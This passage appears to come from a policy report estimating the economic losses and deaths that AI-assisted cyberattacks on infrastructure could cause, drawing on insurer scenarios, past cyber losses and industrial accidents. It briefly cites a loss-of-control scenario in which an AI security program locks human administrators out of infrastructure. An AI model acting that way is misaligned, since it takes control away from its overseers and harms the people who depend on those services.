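| Existing attackers' success rate rises from 10% to 12% | 0 | Not applicable | $3.6 billion |

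The last row matters most for judging large attacks, because states are the most likely to carry them out. If AI raised their success rate by only two percentage points, the added harm would be 500 times the published figure. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the inputs themselves, and they warn that fully automated attacks could increase the number of attempts far more than they assumed.

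The starting values are also doubtful. Sixty attempts a year with a 10% success rate would mean six successful attacks on infrastructure, each costing $3 billion, far more than the public record shows. The values for ten kinds of cyberattack were set so that the total would match the $500 billion estimate for annual cybercrime. The sums in the table are therefore useful for comparing assumptions but not as forecasts.

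The calculation keeps the cost of a successful attack at $3 billion in every case. It therefore leaves out the possibility that AI lets one attacker hit many more targets at once, so its tiny figure for infrastructure is not evidence that a $100 billion attack is impossible.

### How much AI helps defenders

Defenders can use AI to save labour too. Anterola and colleagues cite a project called TitanCA, in which AI agents found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Attackers benefit when many targets share a flaw, but if the manufacturer fixes it before attackers find it, that one discovery makes every site that installs the fix safer.

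Industrial sites benefit slowly from fixes because many take a long time to install them. Testing and installing an update can also interrupt service, as officials believe happened in November 2026, so an operator that updates too quickly may cause the kind of failure it is trying to prevent.

Faster attacks therefore affect some organisations more than others. Suppose AI cuts the time attackers need to exploit a newly announced flaw from 30 days to one. A company that installs fixes after 30 days would be exposed for 29 days instead of none. A plant that installs them after a year would be exposed for 364 days instead of 335, which makes little difference. Such plants were already easy to break into, and were protected mainly because few attackers knew what to do once inside. AI threatens them more by explaining the equipment to attackers than by finding new flaws.

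Some attacks don't need a software flaw. According to Help Net Security, a group that US agencies believe has links to Iran has been reaching industrial controllers since at least March 2026 because their owners had left them exposed to the internet. Disconnecting the controllers would have prevented this, but updating their software would not. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to make water utilities adopt basic security measures, but Sabin reports that it withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

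Defenders have also been slow to adopt AI in industrial plants. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) describes a survey in which 87.7% of respondents were using, testing or planning to use AI for industrial security, but only 7.9% had deployed it for more than one purpose. Nozomi sells security products and co-sponsored the survey, but it had no obvious reason to understate current use.

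AI companies can restrict access to their strongest models, though this probably works better against amateurs than against states, which could cause the most damage. Anterola and colleagues assume that giving access only to vetted users would cut the risk from the least skilled attackers to 0.1% of its level under public access. They assume 9% for the most capable attackers, because a state can pose as a legitimate customer. These numbers are guesses, but the difference between them is plausible.

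Older defences still limit how far an intruder gets. SANS reports that intruders moved quickly from entry to impact where networks were poorly separated, and that the same intrusions were slower and easier to notice where separation was good. Robert Lee of Dragos said in CIO Influence that organisations that could see activity across their industrial networks contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Companies with good monitoring probably have better security in other ways too, so monitoring may not explain the whole difference.

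Finding intruders sooner reduces the number of sites an attacker can hold at once, which is roughly the rate of new break-ins multiplied by how long each one lasts. An attacker who breaks into ten sites a month and keeps each for 42 days holds about 14 at any time. If defenders remove the attacker after five days, the number falls below two, and AI would have to make break-ins more than eight times as frequent to make up for it. The example is optimistic, because ransomware attackers reveal themselves when they demand payment, but a state preparing for war would stay hidden, as Volt Typhoon did for years.

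## How large the economic loss could be, according to insurers and their critics

Insurers estimate the cost of an attack that hits many targets at once because they might have to pay for it. Their estimates are far larger than the loss from any past cyber event. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has published scenarios with losses from $243 billion to $16 trillion. Johansmeyer thinks such figures are too far removed from past losses. By his count, all the major cyber events since 1998 have cost roughly $350 billion in total.

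### What the scenarios are for

A systemic cyber scenario is an insurer's model of an attack that hits many organisations at once. Insurers use it to test whether they could pay all the resulting claims, so it describes a severe but possible event and isn't a forecast.

Insurers need these tests because many customers can make cyber claims at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of making a $10 million claim. Claims will average $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will almost never pass $250 million in a year. But if they all depend on one flaw in shared software, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century.

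European regulators generally expect insurers to be able to survive a loss of a size expected once every 200 years on average. Lloyd's judged that its 2015 scenario fell within this benchmark, though it called the scenario improbable.

### Fifty damaged generators

Lloyd's *Business Blackout* (2015), produced with the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes a hypothetical attack on the grid of the northeastern United States. Hired hackers spend months getting malware into the control rooms of power stations. They reach more than 100 sites, but protective relays prevent damage at 57% of them. On a July day they damage 50 generators, about 7% of the region's large ones. This starts a cascading blackout that cuts power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC.

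Power companies keep undamaged generators switched off until they know what wrecked the others, which prolongs the blackout. About half of the area has power again within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks. Repairs and the search for remaining malware take a year, and nobody ever identifies the attackers.

Lloyd's modelled three versions:

| Version | Generators damaged | Time to restore 90% of the region | Average time without power | Immediate loss | Five-year loss | Insurance claims |
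|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 50 | 2 weeks | 3.8 days | $61 billion | $243 billion | $21 billion |
| Middle | 50 | 3 weeks | 8.1 days | $130 billion | $544 billion | $40 billion |
| Most extreme | 100 | 4 weeks | 13.8 days | $223 billion | $1,024 billion | $71 billion |

The immediate loss is mostly business that companies can't do while the power is out. The five-year loss is the total reduction in US economic output. To estimate it, the modellers assumed that exports from the blacked-out region stopped and that its consumption and labour productivity halved. They also assumed that market confidence fell by 5% to 20%, depending on the version.

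Broken machinery accounts for very little of the cost. In the mildest version, insurers pay about $0.6 billion for the damaged generators and more than ten times as much to large businesses that lost power.

Some of Lloyd's assumptions seem too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Tomes thought operators could probably replace the output of damaged generators within 24 hours, which would make the blackout much shorter. But Lloyd's also assumed that the average diesel backup generator has about 14 days of fuel, whereas US hospitals only have to plan for 96 hours without outside support. It expected few injuries and left most injury claims out of its total. At the death rates from past blackouts, the mildest version of the scenario would kill about 1,800 to 7,700 people and the most extreme about 6,400 to 28,000.

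Lloyd's wrote that "insurers should not believe this type of threat to be unlimited". Its reasons resemble those of the sceptics: attackers need expertise and money, must get past each target's defences and risk punishment, while victims can limit the damage.

### A global payments failure

In the second, much larger scenario, Lloyd's (2023) modelled an attack on a major financial payments system that disrupts business around the world. Its headline estimate was a loss of $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States and $470 billion in China.

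The $3.5 trillion figure is the average loss if the attack happens, weighted across three levels of severity. Lloyd's put the combined chance of the three at just under 4% over five years. Multiplying $3.5 trillion by that chance gives about $140 billion, the expected loss Lloyd's published. An insurer testing whether it could survive the attack would use the loss in the trillions, but $140 billion is the better figure for comparing average costs.

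Lloyd's also described its probabilities as five-year chances but labelled them with return periods that fit annual chances. An event with a 30-year return period has about a 16% chance of happening in five years, not the 3.32% Lloyd's gave.

| Severity | Five-year loss | Published five-year chance | Published return period | Five-year chance implied by the return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | 30 years | 16% |
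| Severe | $9 trillion to $10 trillion (implied by the other figures) | 0.50% | 200 years | 2.5% |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | 1,000 years | 0.5% |

The expected loss is $28 billion a year if the percentages really cover five years, and $140 billion a year if they are annual. The same headline fits both readings, so anyone who uses the scenario to estimate the likelihood of such an attack should first find out which one Lloyd's meant.

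The losses at the upper end are also hard to believe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites two estimates of the cost of the COVID-19 pandemic, $13.8 trillion and $15 trillion, and the extreme version would cost more than either. People can often find substitutes for a failed payment system. When a strike closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970, the Irish kept trading by accepting one another's cheques. This would be harder in a modern economy that uses little cash, but businesses could still extend credit to customers they knew, and governments would have strong reasons to help them.

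### What past cyber events have cost

Johansmeyer responds to both scenarios that nothing like them has happened. In *Lights Out*, he pointed out that no cyber event had cost more than $40 billion and that all the catastrophic ones since 1998 had together cost $326.4 billion. He counts an event as catastrophic if it hit many victims and cost at least $800 million, adjusted for inflation. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* also gives the $326.4 billion total.

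The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because only the total is adjusted for inflation. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) published estimates for all 24 events in 2025 dollars. The largest were two email worms, SoBig in 2003 ($73 billion) and MyDoom in 2004 ($72.8 billion). The 24 estimates add up to about $356 billion. Losses in 2003 alone exceeded $130 billion, though no single event has cost over $100 billion.

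He finds the trend reassuring. About 82% of the losses occurred from 1998 to 2004, and the most expensive event since 2009, NotPetya, cost $13 billion in 2025 dollars. He also compares cyber losses with those from natural disasters, which societies absorb every year. *Rewriting History* puts the cost of disasters in 2024 at $320 billion, while the slides *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (Johansmeyer, 2026) put it at $635.8 billion. On either figure, one year of disasters cost at least about as much as 27 years of cyber catastrophes.

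Johansmeyer himself says the underlying data are poor. Many of the estimates come from popular lists of the worst computer viruses, with no method given. Estimates for MyDoom range from $4 billion to $38.5 billion before inflation, and he calls his figure for the earliest event "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". Even for WannaCry, a much more recent case, Eling cites a cost of about $8 billion in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, twice the figure Johansmeyer chose.

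For SoBig, MyDoom and two other worms, Johansmeyer chose estimates that came from the security firm mi2g or agreed with its figures. Those four worms account for 57% of the total, and critics at the time accused mi2g of spreading fear. If its figures were inflated, past losses were even smaller than he thinks. But the decline since 2004 would also be smaller, and that decline is one of his main reasons for expecting smaller losses in future.

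However, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the International Monetary Fund found in 2024 that extreme cyber losses had become four times as large as they were in 2017. Johansmeyer's data could still be consistent with this, because they exclude events with a single direct victim, such as the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Losses at individual companies may have grown while losses from events with several direct victims shrank.

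The more serious limitation is that his list consists mostly of worms, viruses and failures of business software. None of the 24 events blacked out a region. The list is therefore good evidence about the cost of a widespread computer failure but weak evidence about the cost of a long blackout. The accidental blackout of 2003 is a better guide to the latter.

Both sides have commercial interests. Lloyd's sells cyber insurance, and frightened customers buy more of it. Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker, studies how exaggerated fears of cyberwar keep investors out of the cyber insurance market, and his industry would benefit if they were less afraid.

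### Why Lloyd's loss is 24 times that of the 2003 blackout

Johansmeyer compares Lloyd's scenario with the 2003 blackout, which affected about 50 million people and cost less than $10 billion. The scenario affects nearly twice as many people, and he finds it hard to see why its loss should be more than 24 times larger.

This is partly because its blackout lasts longer. Comparing the cost per person-day without power accounts for this. The table uses the average time without power in each of Lloyd's versions.

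| Blackout | Person-days | Loss | Cost per person-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern US and Canada, 2003 | 60 million | Under $10 billion | Under $170 |
| GovAI's scenario | 700 million | $100 billion | $143 |
| Lloyd's mildest version, immediate loss | 352 million | $61 billion | $173 |
| Lloyd's mildest version, five-year loss | 352 million | $243 billion | $691 |
| Lloyd's most extreme version, immediate loss | 1.29 billion | $223 billion | $173 |
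| Lloyd's most extreme version, five-year loss | 1.29 billion | $1,024 billion | $796 |

Lloyd's immediate loss is close to the 2003 figure. Prices rose by nearly 30% between 2003 and 2015, so after inflation it is, if anything, slightly lower than the most that the 2003 blackout could have cost. We can now split the factor of 24 into three parts, for people, duration and cost per person-day:

1.86 × 3.13 × 4.18 ≈ 24

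The first two factors multiply to almost six and reflect a bigger and longer blackout. Whether such a blackout is plausible is an engineering question. The economic disagreement is over the remaining factor of about four, which comes almost entirely from counting five years of lost output instead of the immediate loss.

Lloyd's counts those years because, after a long outage, businesses might move away, investors might choose other countries and exporters might lose customers for good. It argues that each extra day therefore does more indirect damage than the last, which is why the five-year cost per person-day is higher in the extreme version. But some lost business would only be delayed, and factories can work overtime once the power is back. The modellers also assumed the fall in confidence rather than deriving it. The 2003 blackout had no obvious effect on US growth, but it lasted only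 about a day, so it is weak evidence about an outage of several weeks.

The immediate loss is better supported, so it is the safer figure for comparing scenarios. An upper bound should also include the later losses, in case Lloyd's is right about them. In GovAI's scenario, a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would cost about $100 billion at GovAI's rate, but about $500 billion at the five-year rate from the middle version of Lloyd's scenario. If the blackout lasted 30 days, the range would be about $430 billion to $2.4 trillion.

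### An estimate of $25.4 trillion

The highest estimate for an infrastructure failure in one country is $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion, from work by Stix and colleagues to rank scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In the scenario behind this estimate, an AI security program used across the United States locks out human administrators, and hospitals, ports and other infrastructure slow drastically.

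They based the upper figure on Hurricane Maria, which did about $90 billion of damage, equal to 87% of Puerto Rico's annual economic output. The same share of US output in 2024 was $25.4 trillion. They chose Maria because it also closed ports, disrupted health care and cut off electricity for months.

This is a poor way to estimate the cost of a cyberattack, because much of Maria's damage was to buildings, roads and power lines, which an AI program that locked people out of computers would leave standing. Hurricane Ida shows how much physical damage can add to the cost. It cost $27 billion to $40 billion and caused roughly 18 million person-days without power. That is $1,500 to $2,200 per person-day, around ten times the rate for the 2003 blackout.

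Scaling by economic output also inflates the result, since Americans on the mainland are richer than Puerto Ricans but don't own proportionally more houses per person. Maria's damage was about $27,000 per person on the island, and the same damage per person across the United States would cost about $9 trillion. For a blackout alone to cost $25.4 trillion at Lloyd's immediate rate, it would have to last more than 14 months nationwide. At the highest five-year rate, it would have to last about three months, which is still far longer than the engineering evidence supports.

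For another scenario, Stix and colleagues used a better method. They assumed that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union went unmet for three months, then multiplied the missing electricity by estimates of its value to customers, which gave a loss of about $0.8 trillion to $3.7 trillion. If the shortage were spread evenly over the population, that would be about $230 to $340 per person-day, somewhat above the other immediate estimates but of the same order. The calculation covers only the cost of such a shortage, not whether an attacker or a rogue AI could cause one on two continents for three months.

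### How quickly larger losses become rarer

Johansmeyer's record contains no event above $100 billion, but how much comfort this gives depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Researchers often describe extreme losses with a power law. If *r* events a year cost more than $0.8 billion, the number a year that cost more than *x* billion dollars is

r × (0.8 / x)^α

The exponent α determines how common the largest losses (the "tail") are. When α is 1, an event ten times as large is ten times as rare. When α is lower, large events are more common. The table shows how often losses of different sizes would occur if one event a year caused a loss above $0.8 billion.

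| Loss | Return period if α = 0.7 | If α = 1 | If α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion or more | 6 years | 12.5 years | 44 years |
| $100 billion or more | 30 years | 125 years | 1,400 years |
| $1 trillion or more | 150 years | 1,250 years | 44,000 years |

A modest change in the exponent therefore turns a $100 billion event from something most people would live to see into something that happens centuries apart. All three columns use the same assumed number of catastrophes a year.

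One event a year is about right for the whole record, which has 24 events in 27 years. But only seven have happened since the start of 2009, or 0.44 a year. At that rate, every return period in the table would be more than twice as long.

The exponent is much harder to estimate. Fitting a power law to all 24 of Johansmeyer's estimates gives an exponent of about 0.5, which implies a $100 billion event every 12 years. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in 27 years would be only about one in nine, so the true tail probably falls off faster. The seven events since 2009 give an exponent of about 1.0 and a return period of about 340 years for a $100 billion event. But with so few events, the 95% confidence interval for the exponent is 0.4 to 1.9, which corresponds to return periods from 17 to about 26,000 years.

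Published exponents measure other things, so they don't settle the matter. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette found an exponent of about 0.7 in 2010 for the number of personal records lost in data breaches. Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman estimated about 1.3 in 2009 for the number of customers affected by large US blackouts, which is closer to the subject but includes accidents and storms. In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022) studied financial losses in an industry dataset of cyber events and found that they have heavy tails, but these were losses at individual companies, which differ from a loss shared by thousands of companies.

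The record is therefore compatible with both sides' views. Lloyd's mildest blackout, at $243 billion, would have a return period of 200 years if one catastrophe happened each year and the power law's exponent were about 0.9. Johansmeyer's data don't rule that out. But a power law has no maximum, whereas real losses are limited because crews restart grids, people find other ways to pay, and no attack can destroy more than an economy contains. So although the curve can show that the absence of a $100 billion event so far is weak evidence against one, it can't establish that a $10 trillion event is possible.

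AI could affect this calculation in two ways. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that the number of attacks has been limited mainly by a shortage of skilled labour, which AI is removing. If so, *r* would rise. Twice as many catastrophes would halve the return period of a $100 billion event, from 125 years to about 62 when the exponent is 1. If AI also let each attacker hit more targets at once, the exponent would fall. A fall from 1 to 0.7 would make a $100 billion event about four times as frequent and a $1 trillion event more than eight times as frequent, with no increase in the number of catastrophes. Someone counting attacks would not notice this change until a very large attack happened.

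### What insurers refuse to cover

In 2015, many property policies neither explicitly included nor excluded damage from hacking, which insurers called "silent" cyber cover. Lloyd's estimated that disputes over wording could add at least $5.5 billion to claims in the mildest version of its scenario. It left the attackers unidentified partly so that neither war exclusions nor the US government's terrorism insurance programme would apply.

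Whether insurers pay for a cyberattack can depend on the policy's wording. Merck's insurers refused to pay for damage from the NotPetya malware because their policies excluded acts of war, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023. Lloyd's had already decided that, from March 2023, standalone cyber policies in its market must exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Many cyber policies also exclude failures of the electricity supply or the internet, whatever the cause.

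These exclusions show that insurers doubt they could survive such a loss, but not that the loss is likely. An insurer would refuse to cover a loss big enough to bankrupt it even if the chance were one in a thousand. The exclusions also reduce only the insurer's loss. Even in Lloyd's mildest version, where many exclusions don't apply, claims cover only about 9% of the five-year loss. If a government cut off power to 100 million people, the victims would probably recover a smaller share.

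Some insurers pass part of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose some or all of their value if a specified disaster happens. Insurers issued the first four cyber bonds for the wider market in late 2023, raising $415 million, or about 2% of the claims in Lloyd's mildest version. The interest rates give a rough upper limit on the risk that investors see. For example, a buyer of a bond that paid 10 percentage points more than a safe investment would lose money on average if the yearly chance of a total loss were much above 10%. Investors' actual estimate of the risk is normally well below this limit, because they also want to be paid for uncertainty. The bonds mostly cover claims under ordinary cyber policies, so their prices are little help in estimating the risk of attacks that those policies exclude.

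Insurers' models are hard to adjust for AI because most of the claims data behind them predates capable AI agents. Academic estimates offer a starting point, but they mostly cover ordinary crime. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as GPT-5.5 would add about $55.9 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks. An insurer could use this kind of estimate to raise its premiums. But to decide how much capital to hold, it would need to know how AI changes the largest loss it might face in 200 years, which can't be worked out from an annual average.

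Johansmeyer argues that, given his data, it would be hasty for governments to promise to cover catastrophic cyber losses, and that private insurers could cover more of the losses that are now uninsured. His argument is reasonable for an attack like NotPetya, which cost less than many hurricanes, but less convincing for a long blackout caused by a hostile state, because private insurers have mostly declined to cover that risk.

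## Deaths from toxic releases, floods, crashes and contaminated water

A cyberattack could kill people within minutes by making equipment dangerous, whereas a long blackout would kill most of its victims slowly. Lohn (2025) writes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that cyberattacks could in principle lead to disasters in almost every other domain.

Accidents show how much harm the physical systems can do when nearly everything goes wrong. No hacker was involved in any of these.

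| Accident | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Banqiao and other dams, China, 1975 | Extreme rain overwhelmed dozens of dams | About 26,000 from flooding, by an official count; over 170,000 in some estimates that include disease and famine |
| Bhopal, India, 1984 | A pesticide factory released toxic gas | About 3,800 soon afterwards; over 15,000 in some later estimates |
| Tenerife, Spain, 1977 | Two airliners collided on a runway | 583 |
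| Milwaukee, US, 1993 | A water plant failed to filter out a parasite | About 70, among some 400,000 people who fell ill |

### Chemical plants

The gas at Bhopal escaped at night and reached more than half a million people, many in crowded housing near the factory. The plant had equipment to cool, absorb and burn off the gas, but most of it was out of service. Today many hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, which can halt the process when conditions become dangerous, as MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) explains. This system normally runs on separate computers from those that control production.

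Triton, the malware found at a Saudi plant in 2017, targeted one of these systems. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, its makers designed it to disable the safety system while the plant seemed to run normally. Instead it caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice. Investigators later said staff mistook the first shutdown for an equipment failure and restarted the plant while the intruders were still in its network.

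US prosecutors have charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. They allege that the group also studied similar American refineries in 2018 and tried but failed to hack the company that owned them. No court has tested these allegations. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) warned that the institute was still targeting energy companies.

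The Triton case is good evidence that a capable group was willing to risk a lethal accident, but weaker evidence that the group could have caused one. An attacker who disables a safety system must still push the process into a dangerous state to cause a release, and the public record doesn't show that Triton's makers had worked out how to do that.

The closest example of hackers causing a toxic release was much smaller. Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes a 2024 attack that shut off refrigeration at a meatpacking plant near Los Angeles. An ammonia leak forced workers to evacuate.

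#### Official worst cases

Under the US Risk Management Program, nearly 12,000 sites that hold dangerous chemicals must calculate their worst-case release. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office reported that 123 such sites each had more than a million people living within the area at risk. That figure counts everyone living in the area, not expected deaths, though people sometimes quote it as a possible death toll.

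The calculation assumes that the site's largest vessel fails and, if it holds a toxic gas, empties within ten minutes in weather that keeps the cloud concentrated. Companies may count passive protection, such as walls, but not safeguards that need power, machinery or a person to act. Excluding those safeguards is reasonable for a cyberattack, since a hacker might disable them. The ten-minute release is harder to justify, because a vessel would usually have to burst to empty that fast.

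The population figure includes everyone in a full circle around the site, but the wind would carry the gas in one direction. If the cloud spread across 30 degrees, it would cover a twelfth of the circle, or about 83,000 people out of a million. At the edge of the circle, an hour's exposure might just begin to cause serious harm, so most people near it would survive.

In a planning scenario that the US Department of Homeland Security drew up in the 2000s, terrorists blow up a large chlorine tank in a city and 17,500 people die. The attackers use explosives, so the scenario is not evidence of whether hacking could do the same.

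Real releases have mostly been far less deadly. A 2005 train crash in Graniteville, South Carolina, released about 60 tonnes of chlorine and killed nine people. About 1,500 reportable accidents at sites in the federal programme from 2004 to 2013 killed fewer than 100 people in total. A cyberattack on a plant could plausibly kill thousands if it released a large amount of gas upwind of a crowded district, but even a successful one would probably kill far fewer.

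Repeating the Triton attack would be difficult even with AI's help, because plants that use the same safety computers still run different processes. A mistake by the attackers may also shut the plant down, as it did in that attack.

### Dams

On April 7, 2025, hackers opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, Norway. Antoniuk reports in *Norway police believe pro-Russian hackers were behind April dam sabotage* that about 500 litres of water a second escaped for four hours before operators regained control. That August, the head of Norway's police security service blamed pro-Russian hackers, and Russia's embassy denied the accusation.

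The Norwegian dam released about 7,200 cubic metres of water in total, or roughly three Olympic swimming pools. Banqiao released around 700 million cubic metres, about 100,000 times as much. The Norwegian dam served fisheries, not the power grid, and the water was well below flood capacity, according to Water Power Magazine, so nobody was hurt.

A larger dam has larger gates, and suddenly opening them could drown people downstream. But killing thousands would almost certainly require the dam itself to fail. Banqiao failed because a typhoon brought more water than its spillways could carry. Many dams have a spillway without gates, a low section that water flows over when the reservoir is too full. No computer can close it. Staff can also often operate the gates by hand.

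In 2016 the United States charged Iranian hackers over an intrusion at a small dam near New York City, according to AP's *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026). The intruder could have operated the gate remotely, but staff happened to have disconnected it for maintenance, which left it under manual control.

When a large dam fails, the death toll depends heavily on warning. Teton Dam in Idaho killed only 11 people when it collapsed in 1976, though it released more than 40% as much water as Banqiao. It failed in daylight, after officials had begun warning people downstream, and far fewer people lived there than below Banqiao. At Banqiao, the wave came at night and the storm had cut communications. An attack that also blocked warnings could be much deadlier.

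One dam's failure can destroy others downstream, as happened in 1975. Without such a chain of failures, an attacker who wanted several dams to fail would have to find several that were close to their limits at the same time, which depends on the weather.

### Drinking water

The best-known alleged attempt to poison a water supply may not have been an attack. In February 2021, a worker at the treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for lye, which controls acidity, jump from 100 to 11,000 parts per million and changed it back. The local sheriff blamed a hacker, and for two years American officials cited the case when they asked for money or new rules.

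CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant* reported in 2023 that the FBI had been unable to confirm an intrusion. The former city manager called the incident a "non-event" and said the employee praised for catching it had probably caused it. An information-sharing group for water utilities had earlier suggested a typing error, in which someone meant to enter 110 but left two old zeros on the end and got 11,000. The sheriff's office said the case was still open, so the cause remains unsettled, though an accident now looks more likely.

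An actual attack might not have harmed anyone either. Officials said at the time that several other safety systems would have stopped the water from reaching customers. A consultant quoted by ASCE (2021) described another case, in which hackers changed the chemical doses at an American utility in 2016. The authorities never named the utility, which makes the account hard to check.

The attacks of July 2026 are much better documented. Intruders hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota within two days, and the FBI confirmed similar attacks in at least seven states. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) later raised the number of states. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks.

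In Braham, a town of 1,700, the attack stopped the well and the treatment plant. Residents drank stored water for the couple of hours it took staff to get manual control of the pump (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). The town's water tower usually holds about two days' supply, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). The much larger city of Plymouth found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, and ran those sites by hand.

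Robert Lee of Dragos told McLaughlin that he couldn't recall attackers affecting operations at so many targets at once. Federal agencies warned that the attacks could let untreated groundwater into pipes, but officials found no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, according to George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI.

An attacker can do limited harm with a water plant's own chemicals, because the plant stores only what it needs and dilutes it in a great deal of water. People may also notice the taste or smell of badly overdosed water. The Milwaukee outbreak suggests that inadequate treatment is more dangerous, because people there kept drinking the water for days. Even so, about one in 6,000 of those who fell ill died, and most of the dead had weakened immune systems. Contaminated water could make a whole city ill, but accidents in rich countries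 in recent decades suggest that it would kill tens or hundreds of people, not tens of thousands.

### Vehicles and aircraft

Cars are the easiest of these targets to attack in large numbers, because manufacturers sell many nearly identical ones and can update their software remotely. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist drove it on a highway. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. No malicious hack is publicly known to have caused a fatal crash.

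For a rough upper estimate of deaths, suppose an attacker controlled a million cars, 10% of them were moving, and all of those crashed. American police record about 6 million crashes a year, which kill about 40,000 people, or one per 150 crashes. At that rate, 100,000 crashes would kill about 670 people. If the crashes were ten times as deadly as usual because drivers couldn't slow down, they would kill about 6,700.

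Both figures are probably far too high for such a fleet. Most cars still have a steering wheel mechanically connected to the wheels, and hydraulic brakes that work by pressure from the driver's foot. Manufacturers also check that updates are genuine and usually send them out in batches, so they can stop a bad update before it reaches every car. Cars that steer or brake electronically have weaker protections, and a driverless taxi has nobody to take over. A larger fleet would raise the limit in proportion.

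Software has crashed airliners without an attacker. A program on the Boeing 737 MAX relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor gave false readings, the program repeatedly pushed the nose down. This caused two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. But airliners keep their flight controls separate from passenger networks, and pilots can often disconnect automatic systems. Collision warnings work directly between aircraft, without air traffic control.

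A series of crashes would not continue for long, because controllers would ground other aircraft. On September 11, 2001, American controllers cleared about 4,500 aircraft from the sky within a few hours. An attacker who wanted to kill thousands would therefore have to make many aircraft fail at nearly the same time. Even ten crashes of aircraft carrying 150 people each would kill 1,500. Causing that many failures at once would require a flaw in equipment shared by a whole fleet, and the flaw would have to get through testing and certification unnoticed.

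### Limits that software can't override

Physical safeguards matter because an intruder may be able to defeat several software safeguards at once. A plant might have a control system, a separate safety computer and a mechanical relief valve, each of which fails to act once in 100 emergencies. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million emergencies. An attacker who disables both computers raises the chance to one in 100. If the attacker did this at ten such plants and caused an emergency at each, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10%. Without the valves, there would be a disaster at all ten.

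A relief valve keeps a vessel from bursting by letting some of the contents out, so it can release toxic gas itself, as one did at Bhopal. Plants also need working equipment to catch or burn what comes out, and the surest protection is to store less of the toxic chemical. After the September 11 attacks, the main sewage plant in Washington, D.C., quickly replaced its chlorine gas with a safer disinfectant.

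The Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine, shows what can happen when designers rely on software alone for safety. Its makers removed the hardware locks that had protected patients on earlier models. Software errors then gave six people massive overdoses, and at least three died. One of those errors had also existed in an earlier model, but the locks had kept it from hurting anyone.

Operators can also depend on software to know what is happening. US agencies warned in July 2026 that Iranian hackers had altered controllers in ways that let equipment become unsafe while the displays looked normal, according to a second report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Manual control is little help if nobody knows it is needed, or if the site is unstaffed. Meduza reports that in the Danish village of Tureby in 2024, pipes burst before the head of the water committee reached the pumping station.

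Jen Easterly has called for at least $3 billion in federal grants for state and local cybersecurity, some of it for manual controls and physical safety mechanisms at water plants. These controls and mechanisms would limit the harm even from an unforeseen attack.

### How these deaths differ from those in a blackout

A toxic release kills a larger share of the people exposed than a blackout does, but it affects far fewer people. Bhopal's early deaths came to about 7,600 per million people exposed. At the death rates in past disasters, a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would kill 35 to 150 per million, a rate 50 to 200 times lower. The total would still be 3,500 to 15,000 deaths, or one to four times Bhopal's early death toll.

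Crews can save lives in a blackout by restoring power sooner, but a toxic release kills most of its victims before help arrives. Thousands of deaths in one night would also be immediately obvious, so a government that caused them could expect a much stronger response.

A long blackout could also cause toxic releases that no attacker had planned. When Hurricane Harvey flooded a chemical plant in Crosby, Texas, in 2017, the plant lost the power it needed to keep its chemicals cold, and they caught fire. Officials had evacuated the area and nobody died. During a national blackout, many plants would depend on backup power at the same time, and evacuating people nearby would be harder without phones, traffic lights or fuel.

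## Whether the damage could last, through failed recovery or war

A blackout or a chemical leak can kill thousands of people and still leave a country able to rebuild. People who fear lasting damage usually worry that recovery might fail because the services repair crews rely on have stopped too, or that the attack might start a war that does far more damage than the attack itself.

### How essential services depend on one another

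In 2018 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advised the US president, published *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage*. It considered a blackout lasting weeks or months and affecting tens of millions of people, with a cyberattack as one possible cause. Skinner repeats one of its warnings, that a hospital among the first to get power back might still be unable to function because the water and sewage systems it relies on were down.

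The table sets out the main links between services.

| Service | What it needs from the others | What suffers without it |
|---|---|---|
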